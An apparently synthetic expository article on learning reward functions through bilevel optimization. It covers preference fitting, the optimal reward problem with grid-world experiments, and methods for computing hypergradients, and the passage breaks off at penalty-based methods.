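# Learning reward functions by how well the policies trained on them perform

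## Rewards, policies and the two levels of optimization

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Somebody has to supply the reward, which is easy for a board game, where a win can earn one point and a loss none. It is much harder for a chatbot because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so researchers often learn the reward function from data.

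Researchers usually fit a reward function to data, as they would any predictor, and then use reinforcement learning to train a policy on it. Another approach nests one optimization inside another. The *inner loop* trains a policy on the current *learned reward*, and the *outer loop* adjusts the numbers that define that reward according to how well the policy performs. Mathematicians call this *bilevel optimization*.

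### The learner and its reward

The standard model of the learner's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* π_θ(a | s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. Its adjustable parameters θ are typically the weights of a neural network.

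Running a policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards. The *return* of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Training searches for the θ with the highest expected return, J(θ).

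Most training methods need to know how good a single action is. The *Q-function* supplies this. It is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

Q_π(s, a) = E[ G | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

The *policy gradient* turns those values into a direction in which to move θ:

∇_θ J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t Q_π(s_t, a_t) ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

The last factor is the change in θ that would make the action just taken more likely, and Q scales that change. In practice the learner estimates this average from a limited number of trajectories, so each step is noisy, and training takes many steps. The reward enters only through Q, and a small change to the reward function may slightly change the direction of every step.

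Language models fit the same scheme in a simplified form. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the common treatment, in which the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and each prompt is independent of the others.

### Fitting a reward to preference labels

People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A *preference label* records which of two answers or behaviours a judge preferred. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a data set of human feedback on language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that offices change hands and the user should check. The judge preferred the second answer.

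To turn such labels into a reward, researchers mostly use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer y to a prompt x a score r_φ(x, y), where φ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward. The Bradley-Terry model then sets the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r_φ(x, y₁) / ( exp r_φ(x, y₁) + exp r_φ(x, y₂) )

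Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to every score changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps. Fitting the reward means choosing the φ that makes the labels in the data set most probable. For a robot or a simulated animal, the judge compares two stretches of behaviour, and the sum of the rewards along each stretch replaces the single score, as in *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024).

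*Two-stage reward learning* fits the reward in this way, freezes it, and then trains a policy on it. This is the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make language models follow human preferences. Its known weakness is that the fitted reward is imperfect. With heavy training on this reward, the policy may drift away from the model it started as and, in the words of Liu and colleagues, "exploit weaknesses of the reward model". The common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, which limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward.

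A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of what they want. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target.

### A better fit can give a worse policy

Suppose a policy has to pick one of four outcomes, a, b, c and d, whose true values are 10, 3, 2 and 1. One learned reward, the b-first reward, ranks the outcomes b, a, c, d. Another, the a-first reward, ranks them a, d, c, b.

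| | True value | Rank under the b-first reward | Rank under the a-first reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| c | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| d | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| True value that the best policy earns | | 3 | 10 |

The b-first reward misorders only one of the six pairs of outcomes, a and b, but that pair determines what the policy does. The a-first reward ranks b, c and d in reverse order, which doesn't affect the outcome because a policy that maximizes this reward never picks any of them. The b-first reward would look clearly better on held-out comparisons, but a policy that maximizes it would lose seven points out of ten.

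Counting pairs is a crude test. Bradley-Terry fitting takes some account of the sizes of the gaps, because it penalizes a confident mistake more than a hesitant one. But it still scores every comparison in the data set, even if the trained policy never produces outcomes like those being compared. The two tests conflict only because both rewards make mistakes, since a reward with no errors would win on both. When a model can't avoid errors, the training objective determines where they occur.

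The a-first reward is also more fragile than the table shows. If outcome a is unavailable, a policy trained on the a-first reward picks d, worth 1, while one trained on the b-first reward picks b, worth 3. A reward's usefulness therefore depends on which outcomes the policy can reach. It also depends on the learner, which may be too limited to find the best policy for any reward.

### The bilevel problem

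The bilevel approach puts usefulness directly into the objective:

choose φ to maximize F(θ*(φ)),

where θ*(φ) is the θ that maximizes E[ Σ_t γ^t r_φ(s_t, a_t) ] when π_θ chooses the actions.

The lower line is ordinary reinforcement learning on the learned reward r_φ. In the upper line, F, the *outer signal*, scores the resulting policy. In the four-outcome example, with F set to the true value earned, the a-first reward scores 10 and the b-first reward scores 3. The objective does not include the number of pairs a reward orders correctly.

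F is often the return under a second reward function, the *evaluation reward*. In the reward shaping setup of *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025), the policy trains on an auxiliary reward and is evaluated on the original task, whose own reward arrives too rarely to learn from. F can also be a plain task score, such as the share of a model's answers that a checker verifies as correct, or a measure of how closely the policy's behaviour matches an expert's demonstrations, as in inverse reinforcement learning. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) adds a version in which the inner loop must also satisfy safety or resource limits while the outer loop optimizes the designer's objective.

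The outer objective can also use human preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues sample pairs of trajectories from the trained policy, collect a judge's labels on them, and let F be the log-probability that the learned reward assigns to those labels. The objective becomes F(φ, θ*(φ)), because the reward both shapes the policy and predicts the judge's choices. The usual RLHF procedure also collects new comparisons and refits the reward, but Chakraborty and colleagues object that the refitting step treats the comparisons as given, although the current reward helped to produce them. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, also start from the fact that changing the reward changes both the policy and the trajectories used for evaluation in the outer loop. Chakraborty and colleagues' F still measures fit, though on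 behaviour that the policy actually produces, so a reward could score highly by predicting a judge's choices between mediocre trajectories.

The formula assumes that r_φ has a single best policy, but there may be more than one. If the learned reward gives a and d the same, highest value, any mixture of the two is optimal, and F could be anything from 1 to 10. Multiple solutions are normal with neural networks, since many settings of the weights can solve the inner problem equally well. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2024) point out in *Functional Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning* that the inner solution's dependence on the outer variable then becomes ambiguous.

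Yang and colleagues close the gap by changing the inner problem. They give the policy a small bonus for keeping its choices random, which in an MDP with finitely many states and actions leaves exactly one optimal policy. When a and d are tied, that policy picks them equally often. The bonus also makes the policy change smoothly with the reward, whereas a policy that always takes the top-ranked outcome changes only when the ranking does, and then abruptly. This smoothness matters for any outer loop that uses the derivative of F with respect to φ, the *hypergradient*.

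Saxena and Aggarwal change the outer problem instead. They fix a particular learning algorithm, which samples randomly, and define the objective as the average of F over the policies it returns. This requires no claim that the optimum is unique. It is also closer to what an experimenter can measure, since experimenters only have the output of a training run, never θ*(φ) itself. However, the best φ now depends on that algorithm, and a different learner might need a different reward.

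### The precedent: decision-focused learning

The same mismatch arises in a simpler setting in operations research, the study of planning and allocation problems. Suppose a delivery firm predicts travel times and gives them to a solver, which picks the shortest route. *Decision-focused learning* trains the predictor on the quality of the resulting routes rather than the accuracy of the predicted times. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, set out a general framework for this and found that it often improved decisions while making the predictions worse by standard measures. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, write it as a bilevel problem whose outer objective is *regret*, the gap between what the chosen decision achieves and what the best decision would have achieved. Their smallest example has two items truly worth 2.5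 and 3 and a knapsack with room for one. Predicting 1.5 and 3 leads to the right choice, while predicting 2.5 and 2 has the same squared error but leads to the wrong one, with a regret of 0.5. Predicting 1.5 and 4 doubles the squared error but still leads to the right choice, so the regret is zero.

*PolyStepOR* (2026) notes that the most harmful errors are those near the point where the decision flips, and a predictor trained on decisions can concentrate its limited accuracy there. Mo Liu's tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) explains that training on decisions can do better than ordinary fitting when the family of models does not contain the true one, for example when a straight line has to follow a curve. When the family does contain the true model, a predictor trained on decisions can learn more slowly, because reducing the data to a choice discards much of the information in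 them. The same concern applies to learned rewards, perhaps more strongly, because a single score for a whole trained policy gives little information about which part of the reward was at fault.

The reward problem is harder than the routing problem because the decision takes more computation to find and can vary between runs. In routing, the decision comes from a solver that gives the same answer each time. Even there, Mandi and colleagues consider the computation needed to solve one optimization problem per data point, on every pass through the data, a major obstacle. In reward learning, the "decision" is an entire policy. A noisy learner needs many updates to find one and may find a different one on the next run. Researchers have extended decision-focused learning to MDPs, but *DT²* (2026) observes that these methods generally have to differentiate through the downstream optimization,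 which can limit how complex the models and policies are.

The other difficulty is that a data set for reward learning almost never contains the correct rewards. A firm that predicts travel times learns the real ones the same evening, so its training set contains the correct answers and it can compute regret exactly. In reward learning, the data are comparisons, demonstrations or scores, from which somebody must infer what the reward should have been. The outer loop has to use one of these to measure performance, and that measure may also be a proxy.

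## Why the best reward to train on can differ from the goal

A learner with limited time, memory or foresight sometimes scores higher on the outer signal when it trains on a different reward. This can happen even when the outer signal is perfect, meaning that it scores every policy exactly as people would want.

### The optimal reward problem

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) treats evolution as a search for a good reward function, with each animal's lifetime of learning nested inside it. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but an animal learns from hunger, pain and pleasure, and many animals also explore and play for no immediate benefit.

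Their definition has four ingredients. A is the learner, or agent, with its algorithm fixed. R_A is a set of reward functions that A can use. P is a probability distribution over environments. F is a *fitness function*, which gives a score to a history h, the full record of what A observes and does during its life. The fuller statement of 2010, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defines the *optimal reward* as

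r* = arg max_{r ∈ R_A} E_{M∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), M⟩} [ F(h) ]

The environment M is drawn from P, and ⟨A(r), M⟩ is the distribution of histories that A produces in M while it learns from r. The optimal reward is the one that gives A the highest average fitness.

F corresponds to the outer signal in the bilevel problem, and r to the learned reward. But F scores the whole life, including the mistakes A makes while learning, whereas the bilevel objective scores only the finished policy. The definition is also specific to a particular learner, as Saxena and Aggarwal's is, and doesn't assume that the inner loop finds the best policy.

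R_A must include the *fitness-based reward*, which gives the agent a reward equal to the fitness it gains at each step, so that the rewards over a lifetime add up to F(h). The optimal reward is the best one in R_A, so it can't do worse than the fitness-based reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether any reward does strictly better.

### The Hungry-Thirsty experiment

Singh and colleagues built Hungry-Thirsty, a simulated 6×6 grid that walls divide into four connected rooms. During each of the agent's lifetimes, one corner always has food and another always has water. These locations change between lifetimes. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating stops its hunger for one step. Drinking stops its thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 on each step. The agent can't eat while thirsty. Fitness increases by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking doesn't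 raise it directly.

The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. With a small probability ε, the agent picks an action at random; otherwise it picks the action with the highest Q.

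The reward could depend only on hunger and thirst, so each reward function consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1. The researchers tried 3,240 of them over lives of 75,000 steps. They gave each reward the best α and ε from a coarse grid, so a reward was unlikely to lose merely because the learner was badly tuned for it. This one won:

| State of the agent | Fitness per step | Winning reward |
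|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A fitness-based reward can have only two values, one for hungry and one for not hungry. Many other rewards led to higher fitness than the best fitness-based reward, and all of them penalized a hungry agent for being thirsty as well. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, the gap between the first two rows, and only a narrow range of penalties helped. With some other rewards, the agent went without thirst for much longer but ate too rarely. The pattern across rewards is better evidence than the highest score, because the best of 3,240 candidates may have come out ahead partly by luck.

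The thirst penalty probably succeeds because the update rule carries value back by only one step per update. Under a fitness-based reward, the agent gets no reward for drinking until it has walked to the food, at least five moves away, and eaten, so it needs many trips to learn that drinking is worthwhile. With a thirst penalty, drinking improves the reward immediately.

The small negative rewards probably also encourage the agent to explore. The Q estimates start near zero, so a small negative reward for each hungry step makes the actions the agent has already tried look worse than the untried ones. Fitness-based rewards that gave exactly zero for hunger did very poorly, presumably because they lacked this effect, as Singh and colleagues suggest. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in this kind of task, but it can change how the agent explores, so two rewards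 can express the same goal and still produce very different agents.

### The argument and its premises

The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An unbounded learner that trains on the fitness-based reward earns as much fitness as any learner can.
2. Real learners are bounded.
3. A real learner may therefore earn more fitness by training on some other reward.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) treat an agent as a rule that turns a history into a choice of action, and define an unbounded designer as one who can pick any such rule. That designer can choose the rule with the highest expected fitness, so using a different reward can't do better. Sorg and colleagues call this a conjecture, but it is close to a tautology on their definitions.

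However, it makes learning difficult. Q-learning eventually finds the best policy in a world like Hungry-Thirsty, but fitness accumulates from the first step. As Singh and colleagues point out, an agent's total fitness over its lifetime usually depends more on how efficiently it learns than on the policy it would eventually reach.

Samuelson and Swinkels make a parallel argument about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by aiming at exactly that. People without that understanding do better if evolution has led them to value intermediate things such as eating. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) recounts their example of snakes, which many people fear even after being told that the one in front of them is harmless. People are poor at telling snakes apart and a mistake can kill, so fearing snakes in general may serve them better than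 trying to fear only the dangerous ones.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since every learner in practice is limited in its computation, its data or what it can represent (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018, *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*).

These premises leave room for improvement, but they don't show that changing the reward can produce it. Sorg himself raises the concern that an agent that is bad at maximizing one reward will generally be bad at maximizing others. A substitute reward helps only if the agent can pursue it more successfully and if pursuing it also leads to fitness. Both conditions have to be shown for each kind of limit.

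### Limits that a changed reward can offset

Sorg and colleagues first studied limited planning depth. Their world is a 3×3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent learns a model of the world, plans d steps ahead and takes the action it predicts will earn the most reward over those steps. From some squares the worm is eight steps away, so an agent that plans fewer steps with a fitness-based reward predicts no reward from any action there and moves at random.

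The researchers searched for the best reward of the form

r = β_E · (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. A positive β_c pays the agent for doing what it hasn't done lately, and so it searches the corridors systematically. At intermediate depths this raised the number of worms eaten, sometimes by as much as two extra steps of foresight would have done. At depth 0 the agent ignores all rewards, so nothing could help. At depth 8 and above, the fitness-based reward already produced the best possible behaviour, as the first premise predicts.

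The next experiment limited memory. The agent could plan as far ahead as needed, but it could see the worm only when standing on the same square, and it kept no record of which corridors it had just found empty. Its model predicted food wherever it had found food before, so with the fitness-based reward it kept returning to the same place. It ate fewer than two worms, on average, in 200,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate about 1,200. With the best reward, which put most of its weight on the exploration bonus (0.989, against 0.147 for eating), the agent ate about 14,900. That was roughly two-thirds of the 23,100 or so eaten by a planner that remembered where it had looked.

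Changing the reward also helped an agent whose model was faulty. In this version, the middle of the grid held a dark room of two squares that the agent couldn't tell apart. With the fitness-based reward, the agent kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward penalized the agent for visiting places where its predictions had been wrong. With that reward, the agent took the longer path around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 with the fitness-based reward. The best policy that avoided the room achieved a rate of 0.0903.

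In both cases, the agent's behavior has to change permanently. *Potential-based shaping* can't bring that about, because the auxiliary rewards it adds leave the best policy unchanged.

Singh and colleagues' Boxes experiment shows how a reward that differs from the goal can make better use of learning time. Two closed boxes contain food, which escapes unless the agent eats it immediately after opening a box. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so a fitness-based reward gives the agent no guidance during that half. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards gave a hungry agent -0.01 per step when one box was half open and -0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore practised finding and opening boxes before they contained food. As soon as food appeared, it ate at a nearly constant rate, while the agent with the fitness-based reward still had to learn that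 opening boxes led to food.

### A good training reward is not a description of the goal

The optimal reward depends, by definition, on the learner and the environments as well as the fitness function. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) explicitly writes the set of optimal rewards as a function of all three.

In one case from Sorg's dissertation, the best reward contradicts the goal. In a grid world called Fish-or-Bait, an agent can eat worms where it finds them, for 0.04 points each. It can also carry a worm uneaten to the fishing spot and eat a fish there for 1 point. A Q-learning agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg searched for the best reward for agents with lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

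In lifetimes of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but not enough time left to profit from it. The best reward for these lifetimes gave a large reward for worms and a large penalty for fish. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favored fish and punished the agent for eating worms, so that it would learn to keep its bait. The designer valued a fish at 25 worms throughout. Sorg also tested the designer's reward with the most helpful constant added, to account for the exploration effect seen in Hungry-Thirsty. With that reward, the agent did not switch to fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

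The reward for a 20,000-step life would suggest that the designer disliked fish if it were read as a statement of values. The winning reward in Hungry-Thirsty is just as misleading, because it rewards a fed agent twice as much for being thirsty as for not being thirsty, although fitness is the same in both states. The agent is so rarely in either state that Singh and colleagues left them out when they measured the thirst penalty.

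Such a reward can also stop being the best choice when the agent has longer to learn. Sorg compared the rewards for lifetimes of 25,000 and 26,000 steps. The agent with the 25,000-step reward settled on worms early and stayed with them. The agent with the 26,000-step reward started slowly but learned to fish. It had overtaken the first agent by step 26,000, and its lead kept growing after that.

Some tuned rewards carry over to new environments. Sorg and colleagues reused the reward they had found for the dark room in a world where a strong fan, which the agent's model also failed to capture, blocked the direct path. With this reward, the agent averaged 0.0782 worms per step, close to the 0.0806 it averaged with a reward tuned for that world and far above the 0.0335 with the fitness-based reward. The learner was the same, and the reward penalized its prediction errors wherever they occurred.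 A learner with a better model would benefit less from that penalty.

### Improving the learner instead

If changed rewards only make up for a learner's defects, it may seem better to fix the defects. Searching for a reward uses computation that could have gone to deeper planning, and the first premise implies that the benefit disappears as the learner approaches the ideal. The experiments described so far don't resolve this objection because they don't account for the computation used in the search, which required a separate set of simulated lives for each candidate reward.

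To account for the computing time that adjusting a reward takes, Bratman and colleagues built agents that divide their time between planning and adjusting their own reward. They compared these with agents that spend all their time planning on the evaluation reward. In a small corridor world, adjusting the reward was the better use of time when the limit was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Above that, planning more deeply worked better, and an ordinary planner that looked 11 steps ahead was already optimal.

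They found a similar advantage in the board game Othello. Adjusting the reward nearly doubled the computing time per move at the most demanding setting. But an agent that adjusted its reward and planned less still outperformed an ordinary planner with the same time per move. The agents learned and were scored against one fixed opponent, so part of the gain may come from exploiting that opponent's weaknesses. In a simulated taxi task, however, an agent that had to learn its model of the world while its reward kept changing did poorly.

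Changing the reward is therefore sometimes the improvement that takes the least effort. In Acrobot, a standard task in which a learner swings up a two-jointed arm, Sorg and colleagues found that rewarding the height of the arm's tip often helped more than further tuning how finely the learner represented the arm's position. A designer who can reuse a reward many times also spreads the effort of finding it over those uses. Better engineering will not remove every limit on the learner because, as Sorg argues, the real world is too large to model or learn exactly.

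How much computation the search takes depends heavily on the method. Singh and colleagues could try every combination in Hungry-Thirsty because each reward had only four numbers. The Othello reward had 64, one for each square of the board, so trying ten values for each would mean testing 10⁶⁴ combinations. Bratman and colleagues instead used the gradient ascent method from *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010), while Niekum used genetic search.

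## Computing how a change in reward changes the trained policy

If an outer loop can calculate which direction to change the current reward in, it doesn't have to try candidate rewards one by one. The hypergradient gives that direction. For each number in φ, it has a component equal to the rate at which F changes as that number increases, once the policy has adapted to the change.

### The chain rule

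Suppose that training on the reward r_φ returns the policy parameters θ(φ). The chain rule splits the hypergradient into two parts:

dF/dφ = ∂F/∂φ + (dθ/dφ)ᵀ ∂F/∂θ

The first term, ∂F/∂φ, matters when the outer signal uses the learned reward directly, for example when F measures how well r_φ predicts a judge's labels. It is zero when F is the return under a separate evaluation reward. In the second term, ∂F/∂θ is an ordinary policy gradient, computed with the outer signal in place of the learned reward. The other factor, dθ/dφ, is hard to compute because it describes how the trained policy responds to a change in the reward. If the reward has a thousand parameters and the policy has a million, dθ/dφ is a matrix with a billion entries. In practice, programs compute only the product of ∂F/∂θ and dθ/dφ, which has a thousand entries.

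A choice between two actions, A and B, is simple enough to work through by hand. The policy has one parameter θ and picks A with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The evaluation reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, so F = p. The learned reward is η for A and 0 for B, so φ is the single number η, and the inner loop adjusts θ to maximize ηp. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the two actions are equally likely and close to zero when the policy nearly always picks the same action.

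### Unrolling the policy updates

Unrolling treats training as a long calculation and differentiates every step of it. If J(θ, φ) is the expected return under the learned reward and α is the step size, each policy update is

θ_{k+1} = θ_k + α ∇_θ J(θ_k, φ)

and the response of the parameters to the reward follows from the response one update earlier:

dθ_{k+1}/dφ = dθ_k/dφ + α [ ∇²_θθ J · dθ_k/dφ + ∇²_θφ J ]

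The last term is the direct effect, since changing the reward changes the direction of the policy update. The term before it is an indirect effect, since the changed reward also altered earlier updates, so the gradient is now computed at a different policy and has a different value.

Suppose the example starts with θ = 0 and η = 0, and the policy takes one update with step size 1. The update adds η × 0.25 to θ, so the new θ rises by 0.25 for each unit of η. F rises by 0.25 for each unit of θ, so the hypergradient is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Because this is positive, the outer loop increases η, and the next policy update will favour A. With many parameters, the outer loop likewise increases a reward parameter if doing so would turn the policy's next step towards the direction that improves F. LIRPG, a method for learning intrinsic rewards, uses this one-update hypergradient.

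Unrolling doesn't require the inner loop to converge, and it can account for how the policy learns as well as where it ends up. However, the usual way to compute the derivative is to work backwards through training, which requires storing every intermediate step, so memory use grows with the number of updates. Most implementations keep only a short window of recent updates and ignore the reward's influence on earlier ones.

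This truncation biases the hypergradient. At η = 0 the policy in the example never moves, so each update contributes 0.0625, and the hypergradient after ten updates is 0.625. A window of one update gives only a tenth of that. The sign is still correct here, but it can be wrong when a reward lowers performance at first and raises it later. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, comparing rewards over a short window early in the agent's life would have favoured the reward for eating worms over the one that eventually led it to learn to fish.

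Sampling adds a second source of error. If the learner estimates its update from a single sampled action, the calculated hypergradient is 0.125 when that action is A and zero when it is B. The average is the correct 0.0625, but neither estimate is close to it.

From the second update onwards, sampling can also bias the hypergradient. The reward changes the policy, which changes the data collected for the next update. Simple differentiation treats the data as fixed, so it misses this effect. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) calls the missing term the *sampling correction* and notes that most meta-gradient algorithms leave it out. In the example with η = 1 and two updates of one sampled action each, the hypergradient is 0.106 with the correction and 0.101 without it.

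That gap is small, but it can matter more over longer training. Vuorio and colleagues tested the correction on simple problems in which the learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. Their outer loop adjusted two learning rates, one for early training and one for late training. Without the correction, the outer loop drifted away from a local optimum even when it differentiated through all of training. Adding the correction made it settle at the same point as an outer loop that calculated the gradient by brute force.

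The correction adds a lot of noise because it involves the probability of every sample that the learner has used. Its variance therefore grows with the size of the inner loop's batches, although larger batches normally reduce noise. The unbiased estimate had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than that of the simplest estimate, which used a single update and no correction. Longer windows usually reduced the bias but raised the variance.

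Vuorio and colleagues also found a mistake in several earlier methods, which estimate the second derivative of the *expected* return because they assume the hypergradient needs it. The learner actually steps along the gradient it calculated from its own samples, so the correct derivative is that of the sampled step. Using the expected version adds bias except in special cases, such as a task with no rewards.

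In a second test, an agent in a grid world searched for one of two objects whose rewards swapped every 6,400 steps, while the outer loop trained a small neural network to set the agent's level of randomness. The quality of the outer loop's solution depended largely on the length of the window. The correction seemed to help with short windows but made learning very slow with long ones. An evolutionary method that uses no derivatives learned quickly and then became unstable. Vuorio and colleagues concluded that none of the estimators was good enough for training complex sets of outer parameters. They tested few problems, and none involved a learned reward. But a reward network has far more parameters than two learning rates, so learning a reward would probably run into the same difficulty.

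### Why the inner loop needs some randomness

As the number of unrolled updates in the example rises, the hypergradient grows without limit at η = 0 but shrinks at η = 1, reaching about 0.001 after a thousand updates.

Exact optimization explains both. If the inner loop finds the best policy for the learned reward, it picks A when η is above zero and B when η is below zero, so F is 1 on one side of zero and 0 on the other. At η = −0.3, raising η by just over 0.3 would change the result from worst to best, but the hypergradient there is exactly zero, so it doesn't indicate that raising η would help.

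The small bonus for random choices that Yang and colleagues give the policy removes the jump. The bonus is proportional to the policy's *entropy*, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. With an entropy weight of τ, the inner loop maximizes

ηp + τ [ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives log(p/(1 − p)) = η/τ. The left side is θ, so the best policy has θ = η/τ. Increasing η by 1 now increases θ by 1/τ, and the hypergradient is p(1 − p)/τ.

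| Entropy weight τ | Hypergradient at η = −1 | At η = 0 | At η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined (jump) | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.00045 | 2.5 | 0.00045 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.25 | 0.197 |

With τ = 1, the outer loop gets a useful signal at all three values of η. With τ = 0.1, the hypergradient is ten times larger at η = 0 and almost vanishes at the other two values, so the smoothed curve is close to the jump. A weak bonus can therefore cause unstable steps and long stretches without progress. A strong bonus also has a drawback, because at η = 1 and τ = 1 the policy picks A only 73% of the time.

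The outer loop can recover that loss by raising η. The policy depends only on the ratio η/τ, so a reward of 1 with τ = 0.1 produces the same policy as a reward of 10 with τ = 1. The hypergradient is positive everywhere, so the outer loop keeps raising η, and F approaches 1 without reaching it. Without the bonus, every positive η is equally good.

In unrolled training without the bonus, η appears only in the product αη, so doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling the step size. An outer loop that seems to improve the reward may only be improving the effective step size. The size of a learned reward means little on its own, and designers usually have to limit it. Yang and colleagues, for example, assume a bounded reward in their proofs.

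### Implicit differentiation

Implicit differentiation needs only the final policy. At an optimum of the inner problem, the gradient ∇_θ J is zero. If the reward changes slightly and the policy moves to the new optimum, the gradient is zero there as well. The direct effect of the reward on the gradient and the effect of the policy's movement must therefore cancel:

∇²_θθ J · dθ*/dφ + ∇²_θφ J = 0

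dθ*/dφ = −[∇²_θθ J]⁻¹ ∇²_θφ J

The matrix ∇²_θθ J, called the *Hessian*, describes how sharply the return curves around the optimum. A slight change in the reward barely moves the optimum if the return curves sharply, but can move it a long way if the return is flat.

Here J includes the entropy bonus. At η = 0 and τ = 1, the Hessian is −0.25 and the mixed derivative ∇²_θφ J is 0.25, so θ* moves by 1 per unit of η. Multiplying this by the slope of F gives 0.25, as before. Without the bonus, every policy earns the same reward at η = 0, so the Hessian is zero and the formula divides by zero.

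In each outer step, the program trains the policy to convergence, computes ∂F/∂θ, applies the inverse Hessian and multiplies by the mixed derivative. The memory this takes doesn't grow with the length of training. But the Hessian of a policy with a million parameters has 10¹² entries, so nobody inverts it directly. Petrulionyte and colleagues describe the usual alternative, which is to solve a linear system for the single vector that the calculation needs. A program can solve this system using only Hessian-vector products, which need far less memory than the full matrix.

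One such approximation sums the first few terms of a series for the inverse Hessian. When the Hessian is −0.25, its inverse has size 4, which equals 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ and so on. One term gives a hypergradient of 0.0625, five give 0.19 and ten give 0.236, while the true value is 0.25. Unrolling one, five and ten updates from the optimum with step size 1 gives the same values, so cutting the series short causes the same bias as a short window. The series converges more slowly when the bonus is weaker. With τ = 0.1, ten terms give only 0.56, while the true value is 2.5.

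A larger error arises if the inner loop hasn't converged, because the formula is valid only where the gradient is zero. Take η = 1 and τ = 1, where the optimum is θ = 1 and the true hypergradient is 0.197. If training stops at θ = 0, the formula gives 0.25, which is usable. If it stops at θ = −2, where the policy picks A only 12% of the time, the formula gives −0.08, and the outer loop would lower η and make the policy worse. The sign is wrong because the return curves upwards at θ = −2 but downwards at the optimum.

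The standard theory rules this out by assuming *strong convexity*, which here means that the return curves downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Even the two-action problem violates that assumption. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) makes this objection to implicit methods in general, including PARL, Chakraborty and colleagues' method for human preferences. Implicit differentiation can still work in practice if training ends near a well-behaved optimum. BARFI, a method for correcting hand-written shaping rewards, uses it.

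Petrulionyte and colleagues propose measuring the curvature by differentiating with respect to the function that a neural network computes, rather than the network's weights. In the example, this means using p instead of θ. The inner objective curves downwards in p everywhere, and the estimate at the badly trained policy becomes 0.105, which is too small but has the right sign. Their method suits inner problems that fit a prediction to data. It doesn't solve the problem for reward learning, because over several steps the return is not generally concave even in the policy's action probabilities.

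### Penalties instead of second derivatives

Penalty methods avoid the Hessian by turning the two-level problem into a single one. Instead of requiring the policy to be optimal for the learned reward, they subtract a penalty for falling short:

maximize F(θ) − λ [ max_θ′ J(θ′, φ) − J(θ, φ) ] over φ and θ together

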